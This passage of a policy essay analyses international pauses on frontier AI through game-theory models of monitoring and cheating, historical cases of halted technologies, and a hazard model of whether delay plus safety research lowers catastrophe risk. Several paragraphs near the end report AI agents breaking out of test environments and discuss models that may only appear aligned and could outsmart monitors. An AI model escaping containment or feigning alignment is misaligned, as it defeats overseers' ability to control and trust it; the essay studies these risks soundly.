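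| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the agreement while the other cheats | 0.6 |

These numbers come from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the technology is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

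Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring changes it because a country that catches the other cheating can restart its own programme, which leaves both with 1.0. The time available for this is the response window, which ends when the cheat's gain becomes decisive. Gan takes that to be the moment when the follower catches up. If p is the chance that the other side discovers the cheating within the window, a cheat can expect

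3.2 − 2.2p.

This falls to 2.5, the payoff for keeping the agreement, when p is about 32%. With a 12-month window, inspectors could reach that probability even if they took 31 months on average to uncover a secret programme. A shorter window requires faster detection, which costs more. In this example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country 10.3/w, where w is the window in months. Each country gains 1.5 from keeping the agreement rather than racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. The cost equals the gain when the window is 6.89 months and exceeds it when the window is shorter.

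The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. A cheat who starts in month 24 is as far behind as one who starts on the first day, but has much more compute for catching up.

| Months since the pause began | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
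| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one country would do better to race. The visible gap between the countries has not changed by then, so a government watching only that gap would see no reason for alarm.

Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe under the agreement would fall by about a third if the countries also committed to equal, verified safety research. That would make the agreement more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement would last longer, until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. By then, too little of the example's 36-month pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign.

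All these dates fall well short of Plan A's five years. Planning a longer pause would not change the date of 18.9, but the other two depend partly on the pause's planned length. Plan A may also be harder to police than the example. Gan counts time from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and in his model research goes ten times as fast, for the same compute, once AI surpasses human scientists. Anyone who cheated in 2035 would start close to that level. But six years of practice might make monitoring much cheaper, and the countries could tighten their inspections as the window closed.

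### How much weight the dates can bear

No evidence establishes the payoffs or the cost of monitoring, and Gan presents the dates as illustrations, which are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the honest side needed two months to restart after discovering a cheat, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in a race rather than half, the follower would gain less from the agreement and cooperation would end at month 10.8. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up so fast that the two could never reach an agreement at the baseline cost. China's progress in chips would therefore make a deal harder to police, even if it made the terms fairer.

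In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even when it would probably fail to catch it. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring at the start of the pause, the chance would still be 51%. Nobody cheats if governments calculate as the model assumes, but a government that misjudged the odds or cared more about winning than the payoffs reflect might cheat, and would probably succeed.

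The threat to restart must also be believable, and the fear of a race that makes a pause attractive can weaken that threat. Gan's main scenario has much higher risks than those in the table, with a race at the start of the pause ending in catastrophe 80% of the time. At those risks, the leader would rather stay paused than restart if the follower cheats. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

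Other simplifications make the agreement look either more or less workable than it is. The cost of monitoring covers only resources, but a government may worry more about the secrets inspectors could learn. Even when cooperation is possible, a race remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects the other to cheat does best to cheat too. But Gan also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although a leader in his scenario can be overtaken and still finish first. If a temporary lead is useless, the follower has little reason to cheat, and the agreement is safer than the dates imply.

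### What a cap on chips would change

Cooperation has a time limit only because compute keeps growing. In the main example, compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every three, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If neither country could add chips, cheating late would have no advantage over cheating early. Setting the growth to zero in Gan's equations gives a catch-up time of about 15 months throughout the pause, more than twice the critical 6.89 months. If the cap took effect only after a year of growth, the catch-up time would stay at about 10 months. Either way, cooperation would not end as long as the payoffs and costs stayed the same.

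A cap would do less for countries that are nearly equal. A follower six months behind with as many chips as the leader would still catch up in about five months, which is too soon for an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between them would last about five months without a cap, or as long as the cap held if there were one.

Scher and colleagues would similarly let their Council limit the annual production of AI chips to what members need for replacements and modest growth. They considered also dismantling the existing chips and factories, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the use of current AI and because they thought inspectors could keep track of the chips. Destroying most chips would also make any hidden ones more valuable, since their owner would have fewer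 competitors.

A cap would create a political problem by preserving whatever advantage in compute the United States had when it began. China has objected to American chip controls for much the same reason. A cap on chips also wouldn't limit improvements in algorithms. If a method that needs a third of the computation is as good as three times the chips, algorithms have historically improved at a rate equivalent to compute doubling every seven and a half months. That is not much slower than the growth in Gan's example, so a cap would gain little time if researchers kept improving their methods as fast as before.

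### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

Many people who could accept inspections of data centres would object to inspections of research ideas. In 2023 Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett both argued that a lasting ban on AI would need worldwide surveillance or a dangerous concentration of power. Algorithmic progress supports their argument. If work that takes 100,000 chips today could run on 15 in eight years, governments would have to watch hobbyists as well as companies, and eventually perhaps anyone with a good computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their own draft treaty also concentrates power, since two governments could amend it for every member if they agreed.

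They reply that the world is already heading towards something worse. If somebody builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, between one and ten people might control it, with more economic and military power than any rival and little public oversight. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and control exports, and that a treaty could limit the new powers to a narrow purpose. The comparison with a superintelligence controlled by a few people is a good answer to those who expect one company to win the race and keep control of its system. It is less persuasive to those who expect many companies and countries to end up with similar systems, because they see no monopoly to prevent.

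In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one more prohibition would add little to the power states already have. They say a ban today would not need to be particularly invasive, because frontier AI requires many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They accept that this might change within ten years if research continued, so their case for a less invasive ban depends on controlling research as well.

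Jeffrey Heninger answered the objection differently in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, also in 2023. He argued that bans and heavy regulation have stopped progress in particular industries without disrupting the rest of society or creating a police state. This is a strong reply if the aim is a long delay, since a law that some people break can still slow a field down enormously, but it does not help much if a single failure would be fatal. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. People who hold that view have more reason to keep extending surveillance than those who would settle for a delay of a few decades.

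How intrusive a ban would be depends largely on whether it covers only chips or ideas as well. Rules on chips would apply mainly to companies that already run large data centres, since few individuals own more than 16 H100s. Rules on research would affect what people may say to each other. The MIRI draft would require countries to stop anyone from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. How many people these rules would affect depends on how broadly officials apply them. About 5,000 people do technical work at the leading companies, some 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and probably millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. American law does not settle whether a government may suppress such knowledge when private citizens discover it. The question arose in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* wanted to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped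 its case before the Supreme Court could rule.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect fairly ordinary law enforcement to be enough. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they guess that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. One in a thousand of the people at those conferences is about 70 researchers, more than enough to write an important paper. But they would have no large budgets, could not publish openly, and could test their ideas only on small clusters. If that cut the rate of algorithmic progress to a tenth, the change that would otherwise take eight years would take eighty.

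A pause of two or three years could probably work without limits on research, because a dangerous training run would still need a large data centre when the pause ended. A ban meant to last for decades would need those limits, and its supporters would have to persuade the public to accept them as well as limits on computing hardware.

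## What happened when other technologies were halted

People have tried to halt several other technologies, mostly in biology and weapons research. The results test Vinge's claim that a ban only lets someone else develop the technology first.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that the gut bacteria they used as hosts might pick up genes that caused cancer or antibiotic resistance. On 26 July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. Most agreed that the work should go on under strict rules.

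In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required airlocks and protective clothing for the most dangerous experiments. Some had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a presidential commission, *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violations of the halt and only two known violations of the rules that followed. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that an NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier, and his laboratory announced its success in May. In 1980 Martin Cline,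 a physician in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad, one in Israel and one in Italy. He lost several grants and his post as department head.

This halt was easier to keep than most because it lasted only seven months and the scientists who proposed it were giving up their own experiments. The NIH funded most of the research, so it could withhold money from anyone who broke the later rules. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that even companies without NIH grants followed the rules voluntarily. Researchers accepted a brief pause, but Cook-Deegan doubted that they would have put up with heavier restrictions for long.

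The halt gave scientists time to write rules, but they still did not know how dangerous the work was. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalled that the conference had little data to go on. The NIH relaxed the rules after experiments done under them gave reassuring results. Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibit research, whereas *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites it to show that risky research can proceed under careful controls. It supports both points, because researchers stopped first and resumed once they had agreed on controls.

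### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile them. It now has 188 members but still has no system for verifying that they comply.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated on an enormous scale. In 1973 it set up an agency called Biopreparat to run a secret weapons programme. At its peak the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons*. That is at least five times the roughly 5,000 technical staff that Scher and colleagues attribute to the leading AI companies, although the Soviet figure covers every kind of employee. Many of the institutes officially belonged to the health and agriculture ministries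 or to a supposedly civilian drug industry. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme's full size came to light only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

Biopreparat had existed for 16 years before the first of those defections, so a country's signature on a treaty is weak evidence that it is complying. If inspectors took that long on average to uncover a secret AI programme, they would have about a 6% chance of catching a cheat within Gan's 12-month response window, far below the 32% needed for deterrence in his main example. This comparison is pessimistic, since the convention provided no inspectors and a laboratory is easier to hide than a large data centre.

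The Soviet leaders may have thought they were only keeping up with the United States. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s falsely implied that the United States had a clandestine programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. If so, mistrust helped undo the agreement, as it can in a stag hunt.

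The programme brought the Soviet Union no obvious advantage, perhaps because both superpowers already had nuclear weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the convention's first fifty years. Suspicion continues, though. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, reports that in 2021 the US State Department said explicitly for the first time that Russia had an offensive programme. The department's 2025 report also raised concerns about research in North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025).

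### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that the world's four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five countries could keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. South Africa built six bombs in secret but dismantled them before joining.

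Most countries that considered building nuclear weapons did not build them. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, estimated in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states had undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes. If ten succeeded (those of today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa), roughly 70% stopped short. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of the reason. Some governments relied on an ally's weapons instead, and others gave in to American pressure or balked at the cost.

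The treaty did far less to restrain the countries that were already ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union went on building until they had more than 60,000 warheads between them in the 1980s. In 1946, governments had discussed more ambitious plans to give an international organisation control of fissionable material and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The plans failed, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from studies of the period that a transformative technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible.

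Even earlier, Leo Szilard and other physicists had tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. They arranged for journals to hold back the details while recording who had made each discovery, as Grace describes. The Americans continued their research in secret.

### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so any resulting person can pass the change to their children. Cook-Deegan found that by 1997 every country that had explicitly addressed such changes had restricted them. Germany made them a crime, Britain prevented its licensing authority from allowing them, and an American advisory committee said it would not consider proposals "at present".

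For years nobody could edit human embryos safely. Then CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA, made it plausible, and in 2015 leading scientists called for a voluntary halt. *Trust in Science*, a paper on the proposed ban, notes that some of them had also led the call for the 1974 halt. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. A third edited child was born in 2019. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later tightened its criminal law.

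No other researcher has announced such a birth, but a discreet clinic might never be caught, because an edited child looks like any other. Commercial interest has also grown. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would study embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both presented their plans as research, and American law still prevents the drug regulator from considering an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

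In 1997 Cook-Deegan warned that broadly worded bans might block a related technique, which uses a donor's egg to avoid disease in mitochondria, the small structures that supply cells with energy. Britain legalised a version of it in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported eight births in 2025. Parliament relaxed one part of the ban and kept the rest, which is harder to do when the original wording is vague.

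### Dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes viruses more infectious or more deadly. In 2012, influenza researchers voluntarily stopped some of it for about a year after two teams made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, following safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It paid for a study of the risks and benefits, wrote a review procedure, and resumed funding in December 2017. Donald Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

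The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research applied only to research funded by the US government, and officials exempted some projects. Some experiments may have broken the pause, depending on how one reads its definition of gain-of-function. People still argue about whether coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, partly funded by the NIH, should have counted.

In an older funding ban, the US government refused to support research on in vitro fertilisation for most of the 23 years before 1997. Cook-Deegan describes how the work moved to private centres funded by patients' fees and donations. By withholding its money, the government also gave up its main means of supervising the research. There was less reason for research on enhanced viruses to move to private funding after 2014, because enhanced viruses have no paying customers, whereas AI has many.

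The latest warning is about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. The molecules of life have a left- or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread unchecked. They thought it was at least a decade away and urged researchers not to create one. Some of them had been working towards it themselves. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research to restrict, since mirror-image molecules are harmless on their own and may make useful drugs. Nobody is known to have defied the warning, but so far there has been little incentive to do so.

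### Wider collections of cases

Maas has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology, though many still need analysis. One is a ten-gigaton bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Another is radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Some delays were accidental. Mechanised sawmills went unused in England for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

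In his essay, Maas concluded that restraint had been more common than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests, and that this should make people slightly more optimistic about future restraint. He did not claim that restraint on advanced AI would be easy or wise. Technologies that a single country gave up often took a long time to develop, had uncertain benefits, and produced nothing to sell along the way, and one institution often controlled the work. He thought these conditions were weaker or absent in AI.

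AI Impacts, the group for which Grace wrote, has studied fewer cases in more depth. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which people could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others, and has investigated three. Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Many countries have restricted nuclear power. Medical ethics boards discouraged trials that would have infected volunteers with Covid-19, although such trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

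AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the restraint on these technologies to social norms, especially where regulations back them up. Regulators tend to be cautious because they are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. But a norm that depends on a small group can disappear quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years.

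The main reason to doubt these cases, as AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it's unclear who would have made money from the technologies. A country that used geoengineering to cool the planet would share the benefit with everyone else. An AI company expects to charge for its models, so it has more to lose by holding back than a comparison with geoengineering's total value might suggest.

Heninger, who carried out the three studies, also disputes the idea that restricted research simply moves abroad. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he argues that innovation depends on a few clusters of people, money and institutions that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Countries that build reactors today still use designs from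 before 1970. This is good evidence that regulation in one leading country can slow a technology worldwide, though it applies less well to AI because China already has a strong cluster.

### Cases that nobody counts

None of these collections gives a success rate. People forget weapons that were planned but never built, so restraint looks rarer than it was. Maas adds that when a government gives up a technology, later observers may decide it could never have worked. Outsiders also seldom hear about AI projects that a company considered and dropped. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that people can see little of the decisions made before a system's release.

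Other errors make restraint look more common. Someone searching for examples will find projects that were merely expensive or badly timed. Maas lists early electric cars, whose decline he attributes partly to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries could explain much of it. Secret violations are a more serious problem. A historian listing successful bans in 1988 might well have included the ban on biological weapons, although tens of thousands of people in the Soviet Union were still working on them. Some bans that look successful today may also be secretly violated.

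These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The cases can show that a certain kind of halt is possible and what helped it last, but counting them can't establish how likely the next one is to last.

### Banning use and banning research

Most lasting bans have allowed much research to continue. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work on vaccines and other defences, which makes cheating easier to disguise. According to the Federation of American Scientists, staff at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, spent about half their time on new weapons and half on cures and antidotes. Many countries that forbid pregnancies with edited embryos let scientists edit embryos in a laboratory. In 1974, by contrast, researchers stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments, but only for seven months.

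A limit on use can still slow research indirectly. When countries built fewer nuclear power stations, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaper, and high costs discouraged further building. AI Impacts is unsure how much this would slow AI research, since a company might make a system more dangerous while deploying very little. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments before release. If a superintelligence would be dangerous as soon as it existed, a ban on selling it would not prevent the danger.

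### How AI compares

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and those for the earlier technologies describe the time when people restricted them.

| Technology | Commercial value | Parties able to do it | Chance of seeing a breach | Military value | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Small but promising | A few specialist laboratories | Fair | Low | Partial |
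| Biological weapons | None | Many states | Poor | Uncertain | Wide |
| Nuclear weapons | None, apart from civilian power | Dozens of states | Good | Very high | Wide |
| Heritable editing | Modest | Many laboratories and clinics | Poor | None | Wide on safety, less on ethics |
| Enhanced viruses | Slight | Dozens of laboratories | Poor | Some | Disputed |
| Mirror bacteria | Slight | Nobody yet | Unknown | Low | Wide so far |
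| Frontier AI | Very high | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Good for large training runs, poor for research | High | Disputed |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons, which also have great military value and need large plants that inspectors can find. AI is easier to restrain in one respect, because far fewer parties can currently work at the frontier. But nuclear weapons are not sold to the public, and none of the other six technologies combines high commercial value with high military value. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that many of the technologies people gave up offered modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful right until it must stop.

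Commercial value has not always prevented a ban. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although these were widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, and scientists had measured the damage. An AI company told to stop at today's models could keep selling them, but it would have no obvious substitute for the more capable models its investors were expecting.

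Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work in disputes shaped by economic self-interest or deep moral disagreement. In 1975 the biologists settled the matter before either side became entrenched. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the same contrast with AI, arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are exceptions, but each caused a delay of weeks rather than years.

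Disagreement about the danger may matter as much as money. Berg's colleagues accepted a halt because the people who best understood the experiments were raising the alarm. Some AI researchers and executives have also raised the alarm, but others reject their fears, and so does the American president. A serious accident might change that. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and AI Impacts thinks such events can shape opinion for decades. It warns, though, that public reactions are hard to predict or steer.

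### How often restraint has worked

Restraint failed outright in only one of the six cases, the ban on biological weapons, because a major power secretly continued its weapons programme for nearly two decades. Even there, the ban on use has held between states. The halt to recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months and the halt to gain-of-function funding about three years, and their organisers used the time to write rules. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons and on heritable editing have mostly held, with a few breaches. It is too early to judge restraint on mirror life.

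So it is not generally true that research continues whatever anyone decides. The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that when a ban lasts for decades, somebody eventually breaks it, as happened with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and heritable editing. Yet these breaches did not lead everyone else to resume the work, although the first premise suggests they would. Most countries still have no nuclear weapons, and He Jiankui's example did not start a rush of edited births.

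A few breaches might matter more with AI than with earlier technologies. AI Impacts points out that the risks of those technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear power stations were about twice as worrying as one, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. The precedents are more encouraging for a delay, since most of Heninger's evidence comes from pauses of about fifty years, far longer than the ten years in Plan A. However, none of those pauses held back an industry as profitable as AI.

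## Whether delay lowers the risk

A long halt in building nuclear power stations prevents accidents by itself, because a station that nobody builds cannot melt down. During a temporary pause in AI research, by contrast, existing models stay in use, and when the pause ends, developers go through the same dangerous stages later. The delay lowers long-run risk only if something makes those stages safer in the meantime, and the most obvious candidate is safety research.

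### The danger of waiting

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, expresses the trade-off as an equation for the hazard, the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if none has happened before:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger that a model poses at its present capability. It builds up for as long as the model exists, even if nobody improves the model. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which arises because nobody yet knows how that model will behave. In Gan's model, the total step hazard depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves both hazards for the present model and every later one.

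A pause postpones the step hazard until work resumes, while the state hazard continues throughout. If nobody learned anything during the pause and developers then resumed at their old pace, the pause would therefore add to the total danger.

The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that the monthly hazards still ahead add up to 1.0. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is this total, so it is 63%. Developers now pause for 12 months with a model whose state hazard is 1% a month. If S grows by m each month, the new total is

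H = 0.01 × (1 − e^(−12m)) / m + 1.0 × e^(−12m).

The left-hand term is the danger of waiting, which shrinks as knowledge grows. The other is what remains of the danger ahead.

| Monthly growth of S | Hazard during the pause | Hazard after it | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 1.000 | 1.12 | 67% |
| 0.0086 | 0.114 | 0.902 | 1.02 | 64% |
| 0.010 | 0.113 | 0.887 | 1.00 | 63% |
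| 0.043 | 0.094 | 0.597 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.356 | 0.43 | 35% |
| 0.186 | 0.048 | 0.108 | 0.16 | 14% |

If S grows by 0.086 a month, the pause nearly halves the chance of catastrophe. At a tenth of that rate, the pause slightly raises the chance. The break-even rate is 0.01 a month, which is the state hazard divided by the hazard ahead. If the existing model were ten times as dangerous, the pause would raise the chance of catastrophe even at a growth rate of 0.086.

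Because the break-even point is a ratio, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree about whether a pause lowers the risk. If someone divides every hazard in the example by ten, the chance of catastrophe starts at 9.5%, and the same pause with the same learning lowers it to 4.2%. That reduction is much smaller than in the original example and may not be enough to justify pausing.

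### How much a year of research buys

The rate of 0.086 comes from Gan's main scenario, where it means that a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of all later hazard. Gan calculated it from the AI Futures Project's estimates. The project had judged that AI would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers went at full speed, and about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan represented that system as a 12-month pause and worked out how fast S would have to grow to produce the same improvement. His result is therefore not evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40%, since he assumed that it would. He says nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

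The model is more useful for showing what affects the result, including what companies do with the chips they stop using for capability research. Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers also learn by watching the models they already run. If companies gave all their chips to customers during a pause, they would learn at half the usual rate. If they moved the freed chips to safety research, they would learn 2.16 times as fast as usual. These are the rates of 0.043 and 0.186 in the table, so this choice alone changes the chance of catastrophe in the example from 50% to 14%. Gan also assumes diminishing returns, so a company that put all its compute into safety, instead of the usual 5%, would learn less than three times as fast.

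Slowing down can be worse than stopping if researchers learn little. A company that limits itself to a small research budget still reaches every dangerous stage, and spends longer at each. Gan considers a rule that stretches development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers work with models 21 months old would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay would come near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

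Gan tried ten versions of how safety research might work. A one-year pause that moved the freed chips to safety lowered the chance of catastrophe in every version, by between 21 and 68 percentage points. A cap on monthly risk, which slows companies only when their models become dangerous, lowered the chance by as much as 74 points in one version and raised it by as much as 24 in another. A pause with a serious research programme looks like the safer choice, but Gan assumed in all ten versions that safety research would produce some learning.

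The results also depend on when the danger ends. In the two-country model that Gan used to study agreements, a 12-month joint pause with safety research leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 80% if both countries race. A 24-month pause leaves a 7% chance and a 36-month pause 2.3%, but extending the pause to 48 months lowers the chance only to 1.5%. These figures assume that the first country to complete its development somehow makes the world safe from the other's AI. If the other country continues and its development remains dangerous until it finishes, the 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. Most of the apparent benefit disappears because, in the model, the country behind learns about safety at only half the leader's normal rate. An agreement to share safety research might therefore reduce the risk more than a longer pause would.

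### Learning from models that already exist

Everything so far treats the growth of S as a given. In 2023 Nora Belrose argued that a pause would itself slow this growth, because alignment researchers make progress by trying a method on a model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause at that time would have left them little to correct, because they would have had only GPT-4 and weaker models to work on, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

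She cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study. They worked mostly on theory and small experiments, and in her view little of this work helped with the models that followed. She added that safety and capability are hard to separate. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it both better behaved and more useful, so a rule against capability research might block safety research too.

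In the equation's terms, Belrose claimed that S grows slowly while capability stands still, and that knowledge gained from weak models does little to protect people from strong ones. Gan tested milder versions of both claims. In his scenario, a one-year pause at the start, with the freed chips devoted to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. The result is almost the same if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development. If half of the early knowledge also stops being useful by then, the pause still cuts the chance to about 30%. Waiting for better models before pausing would lower it only slightly more, to 27%.

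Belrose's claims would therefore have to be true in an extreme form to make an early pause harmful in this scenario. The model that exists at its start has a state hazard of only 0.24% a month, while the total hazard still ahead is 1.39. The pause breaks even if S grows by 0.17% a month, about a fiftieth of the rate Gan assumed. That margin is much larger than in the example with a 1% state hazard, where S has to grow at about an eighth of Gan's rate for the pause to break even.

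Events since 2023 support Belrose in one respect, because more capable models had problems that weaker ones did not. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in 2026, and nobody could have learned how such agents behave by studying GPT-4. But the same events count against her view that alignment was already going well, and they suggest that developers had moved on to new models before they understood the ones they had built.

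Researchers can learn a lot without a stronger model, as OpenAI did during its 11-day halt, when AI agents found ways out of its research environments. Explaining her optimism, Belrose argued that AI is easier to align than a person or an animal because researchers can read and change everything inside a neural network. They can do that with any model they already have.

A pause today would also leave researchers with much better tools than they had before 2020, because existing models can do some of the research. Amodei believes current models have greatly increased what safety researchers can achieve. Gan finds this encouraging but notes that it gives regulators no figure they can use. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra in his own paper, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and then checked the output himself.

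This is weak evidence about alignment itself. If an AI agent claims it can escape a secure environment, people can test the claim by watching it try, and they can check algebra line by line. No comparable test shows whether a model shares its developers' aims or only appears to. Researchers who relied on AI for alignment work would have to judge results they might not understand, from a system whose honesty was in doubt. AI assistants may therefore speed up work on security and monitoring much more than work on alignment. Better security and monitoring might be enough to contain models like today's, but they are less likely to contain a model that can outsmart the people overseeing it.

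In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) partly agrees with Belrose. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the system that matters, because they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He suggests, as a plausible pattern rather than a finding, that very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, after which the easy problems run out. If he is right, researchers who paused for a few years near the critical stage would learn most of what they could in a much longer pause.

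A stricter pause would give alignment researchers more time, but they might get less done in each month of it. A limit on only the largest training runs would leave them free to train smaller models and alter existing ones. The MIRI draft treaty would also forbid research into better training methods, so inspectors would have to decide which experiments counted as safety work. Belrose expected that needing official approval would slow safety research substantially.

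### Chips that pile up

A hardware overhang forms when companies stop training more capable models but chipmakers keep making chips. When the pause ends, developers can use the accumulated compute at once and advance faster than they would have without a pause. Improved training methods can also accumulate if researchers keep looking for them.

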